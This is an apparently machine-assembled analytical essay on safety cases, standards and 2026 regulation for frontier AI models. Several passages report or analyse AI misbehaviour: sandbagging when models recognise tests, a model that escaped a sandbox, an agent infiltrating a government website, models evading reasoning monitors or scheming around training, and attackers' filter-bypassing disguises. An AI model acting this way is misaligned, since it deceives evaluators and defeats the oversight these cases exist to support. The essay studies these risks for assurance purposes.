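ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The summary in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists its main topics, including an AI policy, roles and responsibilities, staff competence, and assessments of risk and of the system's impact. Auditors can certify an organisation against it, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a standard for those auditors. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* says that such standards focus on an organisation's practices, whereas the EU's AI Act is about individual systems and product safety. A safety case is also about an individual system, so its focus differs from that of these standards in the same way.

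ISO 31000 gives guidance on managing risks of any kind, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the American standards agency, is also voluntary guidance and is organized under the headings "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage". DataGuard's *ISO 42001*, a guide from a compliance company, classes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance and ISO/IEC 42001 as the only certifiable management system in its family. When a developer claims to follow any of this guidance, a reviewer needs to see what the developer did, because two companies could follow the same advice very differently.

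ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 specifies the form of assurance cases, which include safety cases. It requires a top claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. This makes a case easier to review, but a case with all four can still have a bad argument.

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, goes further by setting out in detail what a safety case has to address. Conforming to it requires a safety case that covers those topics, so a developer could not use conformance as a substitute for one. Its long lists of things to consider might help a team notice an omission, but someone would have to write new lists for frontier models, because the existing ones were written for products with different hazards, such as hitting pedestrians.

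### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, come closest to a claim about how well a product works. Both use integrity levels, which set stricter requirements where more depends on a safety function.

Suppose that the pressure in a chemical reactor would get dangerously high once in 10 years, and that the company can tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. A shut-off system has to reduce the risk by a factor of

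5,000 / 10 = 500,

so it may fail at most once in every 500 times that it has to act. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels for such systems:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
| 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The shut-off system needs to be towards the better end of level 2. The level determines how engineers must design and check the system. ISO 26262 assigns levels from A to D by rating how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could avoid the harm.

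Engineers can compare the target for hardware with failure records, but for software they mostly rely on stricter development methods at higher integrity levels and trust that these produce fewer dangerous faults. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge long-standing reservations about integrity levels but think that equivalent standards for frontier AI could be useful. They see Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as possible analogues.

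The AI levels are less like integrity levels than they appear. An integrity level is based on a risk assessment and specifies how reliable a safety function must be, whereas the AI levels are based on what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers rarely connect their levels to probability and severity, and that it is unclear whether the same level represents the same risk in different areas, such as biological weapons and automated AI research. A reviewer therefore cannot infer how often M's safeguards fail from their level.

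The failure rate of M's filter would be harder to measure than that of a reactor's shut-off system. To be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1 dangerous request in 500, testers need about 1,500 attempts without a miss, which a computer could run in an afternoon. But attackers, unlike the pressure in a reactor, look for weaknesses. An attacker who finds one disguise that works can use it every time, so the failure rate for that attacker may be close to 100%.

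A better standard to cite may eventually be available. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed a series on functional safety and AI systems (ISO/IEC TS 22440) and guidance on risks from generative AI as under development. The international committee responsible had published 44 AI standards and was working on another 48.

### Safety frameworks compared with risk management standards

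Until there are standards for frontier AI, developers rely mainly on their own safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, compared the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta had in 2025 with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and some related safety standards. They largely left out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only part of what it covers.

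The standards and the frameworks differ most in how they start the search for hazards. The standards describe a process that should cover sources of risk, possible events, effects on different groups and the limits of what people know, without naming the risks. The frameworks mostly name a few risks and then assess those. OpenAI's includes a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Read literally, these criteria would exclude a catastrophic hazard that nobody can yet measure. A developer could follow such a framework perfectly and still have no support for the completeness claim.

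Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers rely heavily on model evaluations but seldom explain in their frameworks how a score translates into the likelihood or severity of harm, or how to combine the results of several methods. Under the standards, an organisation should use its analysis to estimate both likelihood and severity.

ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only if it systematically evaluates how the differences between the two could affect hazardous situations. Meta uses comparable models to decide which tests to run, and Anthropic asks whether a new model is notably more capable than earlier ones before deciding on a fuller assessment. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether any developer studies the differences as carefully as ISO 14971 requires. This matters because one change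 in behaviour can make an old safeguard unreliable, as it did with the persistent model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox.

The frameworks do better than the general standards in other areas. They include early tests that trigger more thorough ones, staged releases, and tests with the extra software that users are likely to add, all of which the general standards rarely mention. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and the IEC reviews its own every three to 12. A developer could therefore release many new models between reviews of a standard.

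Ziosi and colleagues sensibly recommend combining the two. But their study compares documents, and they accept that companies may do more internally than they publish. The study does not show that companies that follow ISO 31000 find more hazards, so conformance to that standard is still better evidence that a company searched broadly than that its search succeeded.

### European standards in late 2026

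Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are behind schedule on standards for the AI Act. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

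The first standard appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date from which it applies as a harmonised standard.

A company cannot simply use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show that it has the quality management system the AI Act requires, because the European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with that system. *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, identifies one element that is entirely missing from ISO/IEC 42001, a strategy for complying with the regulation. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) records that the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 became a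 European standard in 2026, but that alone does not create a presumption of conformity, which requires a citation in the Official Journal.

The standard closest to a claim about hazards is prEN 18228, on AI risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the drafters finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before a public enquiry. Portail Qualité still listed the standard as under development in July 2026.

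Even a complete set of standards would not cover M as a model, because the current work is about "high-risk AI systems", such as software that ranks job applicants. For general-purpose models, the EU has a voluntary Code of Practice, but following it does not give a provider the presumption of conformity. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission has delayed the start of technical standards for these models to test the code first.

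### A certificate in a case about biological misuse

Suppose the company behind M wants to argue that the risk of someone using M to carry out a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people stays below its limit during a year of monitored access. Its evidence includes a red-team report, tests of the filter and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

A reviewer should first check what the certificate covers. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* explain that the certificate held by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers its AI management process for specified services, and that using AWS does not automatically certify its customers. If the company runs M on AWS, it cannot rely on AWS's certificate. The company's own certificate may cover an older chatbot but not M.

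If M is in scope, the certificate supports some parts of the case much better than others:

| Claim in the safety case | Support from the certificate | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Named people are responsible for M's risks | Good | Proof that they can delay a release |
| The company assesses M's risks by a documented process | Good | The assessment itself |
| The assessment includes every serious route to a biological attack | Very little | The method of the search, and a review by outside biologists |
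| The red-team report is reliable | A little | Test records and the testers' qualifications |
| M cannot give a novice usable help | None | Tests of M, and an argument that they resemble real attempts |
| The risk is below the limit | None | An argument from the test results to a probability |

The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk under ISO/IEC 42001. An auditor could correctly find that the company followed its criteria even if they permitted far too much risk. The risk assessment behind the certificate is better evidence than the certificate, because a biologist can read the assessment and notice that it omits, for example, a customer who already works in a laboratory.

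How far should the certificate raise a reviewer's confidence in the red-team report? Suppose that the reviewer thinks the company is as likely to be careless as careful, and that 90% of careful companies and 60% of careless ones would obtain a certificate. The chance that this company is careful rises from 50% to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

That is some evidence, but if customers insisted on certificates and every company got one, the figure would go back to 50%. A reviewer could learn more by asking to see the problems the audit found and how the company fixed them.

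In a GSN diagram, the certificate belongs in a circle under a modest claim about the company's process, not under any claim about what M can do. As evidence, it can also become outdated between audits, which usually happen about once a year. If a new laboratory technique made M's answers more dangerous in March, the certificate would still be valid in April, whether or not anyone at the company had noticed.

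## The evidence behind the claims and the confidence it gives

Evidence strongly supports a claim if the evidence would probably have been different had the claim been false. So for each kind of claim about the hypothetical model M, a reviewer can ask how the company could have got the same evidence if the claim were false.

| Kind of claim | Evidence it needs | How it could still be false |
|---|---|---|
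| M cannot do something dangerous | Capability tests, with records of how hard the testers tried | M has an ability that the testers failed to bring out |
| A safeguard works | Attacks on it by outside red-teamers, and logs of what it caught in use | Real attackers use a method that nobody tried |
| The company searched systematically for hazards | The method and worksheets, the participants' expertise, and a separate search by outsiders | Both groups had the same blind spot |
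| The company meets a standard | The audit's scope, the problems it found and how the company fixed them | Daily practice differs from what the auditors saw |

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, compare how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. In one example, with invented numbers, correct software passes its tests 98.5% of the time, but incorrect software also passes 33% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely if the software is correct. Incorrect software passes partly because the procedure that judges each output can miss errors. If the engineers first make sure the specification is clear enough to test against, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time, and the ratio rises to about seven and a half. The company behind M might similarly learn more by improving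 how it grades its tests than by running more of them.

### Joining the evidence to the claim

Barrett and colleagues sketch the reasoning that Feakins and colleagues find missing between the evidence and the claim about novel cyberattacks. One part is the seven-day shutdown argument, which allows one day to detect an attack, five to revise the safety case and one to take the model offline. The imaginary developer also claims that an AI-enabled attack would do no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days, because no past novel attack did more than that in the seven days after its detection.

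Writing this argument out lets a reviewer find problems with it. AI might make attacks faster than any in the past. The two seven-day periods also start at different times, because only the developer's includes the day before detection. Somebody also has to decide that losses of up to $1 billion are acceptable. Barrett and colleagues invented the details as an illustration and don't claim that the argument is strong.

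### Recording the reasons for doubt

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* distinguishes doubts about claims, evidence and reasoning. Suppose the company claims that M cannot help a novice make a poison, because M failed a set of chemistry questions. A report that a novice made one with M's help would be a rebutting defeater, because it contradicts the claim. A wrong answer key would be an undermining defeater, because it discredits the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, M might fail written questions but still be good at spotting mistakes in photographs of an experiment.

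Under Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, an open defeater leaves the claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it. The team can refute the defeater, or change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies. Otherwise, the team must show that the remaining risk is negligible and accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Small doubts can add up, so Bloomfield and Rushby might accept ten minor warnings from a code-checking program, but not 100. *Assurance 2.0* requires the finished case to record the defeaters and the responses to them, so a reviewer can see which objections the company considered.

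Barrett and colleagues want people outside the team, and then outside the company, to look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the safety case), partly to counter confirmation bias. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of inadvertent launch. They also advise teams to start with the doubts that are easy to check and likely to be correct, since even one can force a redesign.

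These rules are hard to apply to the completeness claim. Nobody can refute "we may have missed a hazard", so the company has to accept it as a residual doubt, which means assessing the risk from hazards it doesn't know about. Barrett and colleagues face this problem with novel cyberattacks. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot predict the attacks, but it cannot estimate the harm from an attack the monitoring misses. They suggest arguing that the system and its surroundings could withstand surprises, which would be hard to show for a catastrophe.

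### How doubts add up

Suppose M's safety case depends on ten claims, all of them necessary, and the reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

The reviewer can add up the doubts about the claims without assuming that the claims are independent. If each of ten claims has a 5% chance of being false, the doubts add up to 50%, so the chance that all ten are true is at least 50%. It could be as high as 95% if the same mistake would make all ten false together.

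A false claim doesn't necessarily make M dangerous, because M might be safe for some other reason. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore describe a way to combine confidence in the argument with the risk if the argument is wrong:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Here P is the reviewer's confidence in the argument. Suppose the safety case concludes that M has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a disaster this year, but the chance is 1 in 1,000 if the argument is wrong. At 95% confidence, the overall risk is

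0.95 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/20,000.

That is about 500 times the risk stated in the conclusion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The reviewer would need to be 99.99% confident in the argument to get the overall risk down even to 1 in 5 million. The company might do better to reduce the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, for example by giving fewer people access to M.

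Barrett and colleagues applied both ways of combining confidence to their seven-day shutdown argument. They used made-up but not unreasonable inputs, such as 60% confidence that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. Multiplying the confidences gave 20% confidence in the conclusion, while adding up the doubts gave a lower bound of zero. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they calculated that a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the argument's seven components. This is their most useful result, because it doesn't depend on the made-up inputs. The shutdown argument is only a small part of one branch of a safety case.

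No standard for frontier AI specifies how much confidence is enough. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, requires more evidence where a failure would be worse. Rushby (2017) counts 71 objectives for the most critical software, 33 of which need independent checks. For software at level D, three levels lower, he counts 26 objectives, five of which need independent checks. A developer following DO-178C knows when it has done the required work, even if nobody can translate that work into an exact probability.

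### When to multiply and when to average

If the company calculates its confidence by multiplying, splitting a vague claim into five precise ones usually lowers the result, even though the argument has improved. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both calculations in earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use. Their newer method depends on how the claims are related.

One method of combining two independent kinds of evidence for the same claim is to multiply the doubts about them. With 5% doubt about one and 10% about the other, the remaining doubt is 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. The method then multiplies this figure by the confidence that the two are sufficiently independent. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the better evidence alone. Extra evidence in favour of a claim shouldn't reduce confidence in it, so a reviewer would be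 wiser to treat 95% as the minimum here.

For stages that depend on one another, such as detection followed by shutdown, Bloomfield and Rushby still multiply the chances that each stage works given that the earlier ones did. They consider this the correct method for Barrett and colleagues' example, where it gives about 22%.

One method averages confidence across separate hazards, giving more weight to the hazards that cause more concern. With ten equally weighted hazards and 95% confidence in the controls for each, the average is 95%, whereas multiplying the ten figures gives about 60%. The average is right if the model will encounter only one of the ten hazards and nobody knows which. But a model with a million customers may well encounter all ten, and then every control has to work, so 60% is the better figure if the controls succeed or fail independently.

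### Whether the numbers can be trusted

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, written for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques. They tried to reproduce the published examples, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. Nine of the techniques gave an implausible answer in at least one case. Only two of the 12 had undergone any empirical assessment. They concluded that such techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

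Bloomfield and Rushby recount that when Graydon and Holloway reduced the confidence that a hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.01%, the technique's calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A board relying on the calculated safety figure would have had almost no warning that the list could not be trusted to be complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies by the confidence in the list, which lowers the original 89.5% to 76.5%. If that confidence were 0.01%, they would reject the argument before calculating anything, because they first require every claim to be credible. This treats the completeness claim much better, since a reviewer can never be more confident in the argument than in the list. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids some known errors, but they do not validate it by showing that its results match how often systems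 turn out to be safe.

Many practitioners are also sceptical of numerical confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and one positively. Miller (2018), in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, argues that risk predictions distort people's understanding and draw effort away from well-reasoned arguments. But verbal estimates can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that people involved in the decision to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs interpreted "fair chance" differently.

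Choosing the inputs is also a problem, because someone has to decide whether a claim deserves 80% or 95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues tried to make these judgements repeatable by using 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a panel of experts. Each copy had a role, such as economist or policy analyst, and over up to five rounds it could revise its estimate after reading a summary of the others'. On 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, the panel's probabilities matched the frequency of events more closely than the site's own forecasts did.

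The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to prove correct. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, which is too close to help a developer much in deciding which defeater to investigate first. Repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points, so the method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge and can all be wrong together.

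For now, the calculations are most useful for finding weak points, which they can do even if nobody should believe the overall figure they produce. Suppose M's figure barely changes when the reviewer doubles the doubt about the filter, but falls sharply when the reviewer doubles the doubt about the capability tests. The company then knows to look for more evidence about the tests.

### When a model recognises the test

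Unlike a steel beam, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported models that wrote in their reasoning that a situation looked like a test. After reading that a high score would lead to restrictions on them, models in some experiments deliberately answered questions wrongly, which researchers call sandbagging.

Sandbagging threatens inability claims, because a sandbagging model can do more than its score suggests. Claims that a model behaves well are also weaker if it can recognise tests, since it may behave better when it detects that it is being observed. Tests of a separate filter are less vulnerable, because the result doesn't depend on the model if red-teamers write the dangerous messages themselves.

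The effect on a capability test can be large. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that M can help with a certain attack. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model that has it and tries its best fails only 5% of the time. If M fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to

(0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.70) ≈ 2%.

Suppose that a capable M has a 50% chance of recognising such tests and holding back. It would then fail about 52% of the time, and the reviewer's figure after a failure would be about 18%. Nine more tests of the same kind would hardly change this figure, because the results would not be independent. A model that holds back in one test would probably hold back in all of them.

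The company needs evidence that would not fail for the same reason. It could train M on the task, rewarding correct answers to make it harder for M to hold back. It could also compare M's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in monitored real use. Neither is conclusive, because a model might resist the training, and nobody wants to first discover a dangerous ability in real use. Barrett and colleagues' panel gave the defeater about models scheming to get around such training only 19%, by far the lowest of its estimates. But GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, before most of the research on this problem.

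### Keeping the case current

An accurate test result can become outdated too. Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly got better results from an unchanged model by giving it better tools or more computing time. Attackers can do the same, and if they have the model's weights, they can also train it on their own data. The company may not find out about these improvements.

A dynamic safety case links the claims to things that the company keeps checking after release. The company decides in advance which changes will trigger a review, and what it will do in the meantime. For M, it might set these triggers:

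| Claim | Trigger | Until the review is finished |
|---|---|---|
| M cannot attack a power grid alone | With a new tool, M's score on the simulated grid rises from 15% to 30% | Withhold the tool |
| The filter blocks requests for attack code | Someone publishes a way around it | Restrict M to vetted customers |
| No large hazard is missing from the list | An incident matches nothing on the list | Suspend the feature involved and search for related hazards |

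Triggers work only if somebody notices the change, so the safety case also needs an expiry date. Suppose the company considers M dangerous at a score of 50% on the simulated grid, and expects better tools to add five percentage points every three months. Starting from 15%, M would reach the limit after 21 months. A 12-month expiry date allows for improvement up to 1.75 times as fast as expected. The company would still need to rerun the tests whenever it changed M itself.

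Once the case expires, the top claim should count as unsupported, just as it would if a reviewer had found an unanswered defeater. Making the company act on that is difficult. A successful shutdown drill shows that engineers can switch M off, but not that executives will agree to it while customers are paying. Barrett and colleagues include this doubt in their sketch. The company could reduce this doubt by ending access to M automatically on the expiry date unless a named person approves a revised case. Executives would then have to decide to keep M running, and the company would have a record of who decided and on what evidence.

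## What laws and developers require in 2026

M's developer has to write a safety case only if a law or its own policy requires one. A rule could require the developer to claim that it identified M's hazards systematically, to claim that it met recognised standards, or to write a full safety case arguing that M is safe enough. Most of the rules in force in December 2026 instead require a published safety framework, which doesn't have to argue anything about M. The EU comes closest to requiring a full safety case, although it doesn't use the term.

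### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. Under Article 55, such a company must test its model adversarially "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". It must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The company must therefore look for hazards, but it doesn't have to argue that it found all the large ones.

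The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice (2025) turns the duty into steps. M's developer would have to:

1. List the risks that M could pose, using what it knows about M, similar models and outside research, and decide which of them are systemic. The list must always include four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.
2. Write scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm.
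3. Analyse each risk by testing M, modelling the scenarios, and estimating probability and severity.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it set in advance and a safety margin. If they aren't, it must reduce them before going ahead.
5. Send a model report to the EU's AI Office.

In the model report, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how it made the decision and document the earlier steps, including how it searched for risks.

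Much of this amounts to a safety case, though it has a different name. "The systemic risks from M are acceptable" is a top claim, and the foreseeable conditions resemble the triggers for reviewing a dynamic safety case. The code clearly requires a claim that the company searched systematically, but not the completeness claim, because a company could follow every step without arguing that the risks it left off the list are small. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval before putting M on the market.

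Under the code, a company should also use independent outside evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying with the Act.

*Safety and Security Framework* (2025), hosted by METR, is an example of a policy written in the code's terms. Under it, a developer assesses the four risks it must cover, looks for others specific to the model, and decides whether each risk and the "overall systemic risk" are acceptable. A later version of the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) adds that independent assessment "may inform decisions", which is weaker than the code.

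### What American states ask for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", assesses dangerous capabilities, uses third parties and secures unreleased models.

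This duty requires a developer to describe how it uses standards, but not to conform to them. A developer could arguably meet it by writing that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and borrowed two ideas. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's framework under SB 53, uses different wording for different standards. It describes OpenAI's approach to AI risk as "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, and its information security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards. It also reports ISO 27001 certification. Of these claims, an outside auditor has confirmed only the certification, which concerns the protection of data and model weights, not what the model can do.

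SB 53 also sets much of the hazard list. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, through one of a few routes such as assisting with weapons, committing crimes without supervision or escaping control. A developer can cover every route in the statute and still miss a hazard that takes another. The definition also doesn't specify a probability, so one company might accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident while another accepts no more than 1 in a million, and both could publish a framework that satisfies the law.

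When a developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That gives published claims some legal weight, but it also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones. "We use structured processes to identify risks" is much harder to prove false than "We applied STPA to every control action and found 43 loss scenarios". To get claims as specific as the second, legislators would have to require them.

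New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but is stricter about reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) lists OpenAI's support for all three and urges other states to converge on the same safeguards. OpenAI hopes that Congress will eventually make them national law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

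None of the three requires a full safety case. Audits could still make a difference, depending on what the auditor is allowed to question. An auditor who only checks whether a developer follows its own framework will miss any hazard the framework omits.

The auditors also need some oversight, which two Californian bills awaiting the governor's decision in September 2026 would provide. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would create registration and independence requirements for AI auditors. Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities led OpenAI to support some of the bills it had previously declined to endorse.

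### Australia's plan and two proposals from developers

On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that it would legislate for frontier AI. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
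- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". There was no draft bill, and the government had not defined a "serious risk" or a frontier AI company. As announced, the plan would require a company to look for hazards and to keep up with standards, but not to write a safety case. The published framework could become a safety case if the legislation required the company to justify each model, or it could remain a general policy, as in California.

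On the same day, the government released a review of an incident in which an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. One of the review's 18 recommendations was that the government explore protections for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement about frontier AI doesn't mention such protections. They matter for finding hazards because a near miss at one company may be the first sign of a hazard that every other company has overlooked, and a company that expects its report to be used against it in court has a reason not to report.

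Anthropic gave US lawmakers a draft federal bill in October. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The government could block a release if it determined that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control.

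The power to block a release in Anthropic's bill is stronger than anything in the state laws, but the bill puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case puts it on the company. If the tests of M were inconclusive, M would go on sale under the bill because the government could not show an imminent danger. A rule that required a persuasive safety case would keep M off the market until the company could show that it was safe enough. Inconclusive evidence is probably the most common situation for a new kind of model, so the burden of proof may matter more than the list of duties.

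InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. Before a model passed each set capability threshold, its developer would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place. For the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor what the model does.

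OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

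### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise

Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing these risks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. The review is a detailed analysis meant to show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the requirement also applies to large-scale internal use.

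The safety case review requirement is limited because it doesn't apply to a model that stays below every level. For such a model, the company doesn't have to make the argument Buhl and colleagues ask for, that the levels are in the right places. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, reports that plans for responding to a model that reaches an alert threshold go to corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council.

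The same comparison includes Anthropic's earlier promise to develop an "affirmative case" about models that pursue misaligned goals. The case would identify the "most immediate and relevant risks" and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This is quite close to a safety case for one hazard, but the wording doesn't commit Anthropic to showing that the other risks are small.

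Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3 relies on regular Risk Reports, in which the company explains how its models' capabilities, the threats it has identified and its safeguards fit together, and assesses the overall risk. A Risk Report is closer to a safety case than a system card is, because it contains an argument as well as test results.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the new policy also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A Risk Report could therefore conclude that a risk is too high, and Anthropic could still proceed because a rival was close behind. A reasonable argument for this is that a pause by the most careful company might only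 hand the lead to a less careful one. But the case for proceeding then depends on claims about competitors as well as the model, so evidence about the model alone cannot support it.

Anthropic piloted this kind of document in 2025 with a report on sabotage, which concluded that the risk from its models was very low but not negligible. The report works through a list of ways a model could sabotage the organisation using it, so its argument depends on that list being complete. It doesn't need external standards, because it assesses the risk directly from the model's behaviour, abilities and surroundings. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning.

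### OpenAI's governance framework, claim by claim

OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. The company's own approach is still based on an older document, the Preparedness Framework. Comparing the two shows that a hazard list can come from legal requirements or from a developer's own approach.

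OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It leaves persuasion to other policies. The newer framework has the four areas from the EU's code, including harmful manipulation. The lists differ because OpenAI chose the first by applying its own criteria and the second follows the law, not because of anything about the models.

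In the newer framework, OpenAI reports "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, which draw on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, industry bodies and governments. OpenAI names no method such as HAZOP or STPA. A reviewer could not tell from this description which questions anyone asked, or whether two teams had searched for risks independently.

OpenAI then sorts capabilities into tiers. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because, if the comparison were with the tools of 2026, each developer could argue that its model added little to the help competitors' models already gave. The risk could then keep rising without any model reaching tier 2.

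Under the tiers for loss of control, a model at tier 2 can reliably evade detection by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. As with sandbagging, M could use that ability during the test and appear to be at tier 1. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

The tiers also leave parts of the list without much analysis. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, but says its work on manipulation is at an early stage, and the framework has no table of tiers for it. OpenAI also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks outside a classified setting. A reviewer should prefer these admissions to invented precision, but the company still has to decide whether those risks are acceptable.

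OpenAI's acceptance decision is the part of its process most like a safety case. The company treats a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Uncertainty so handled counts against release, as it should when the reader presumes that a system is unsafe. OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. If the risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further safeguards.

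Against the claims that a full safety case would need, the framework comes out like this:

| Claim | How the framework treats it |
|---|---|
| The company searched systematically for hazards | Claimed, without naming a method |
| No large hazard is missing from the four areas | Absent; OpenAI calls them the areas it "currently addresses" |
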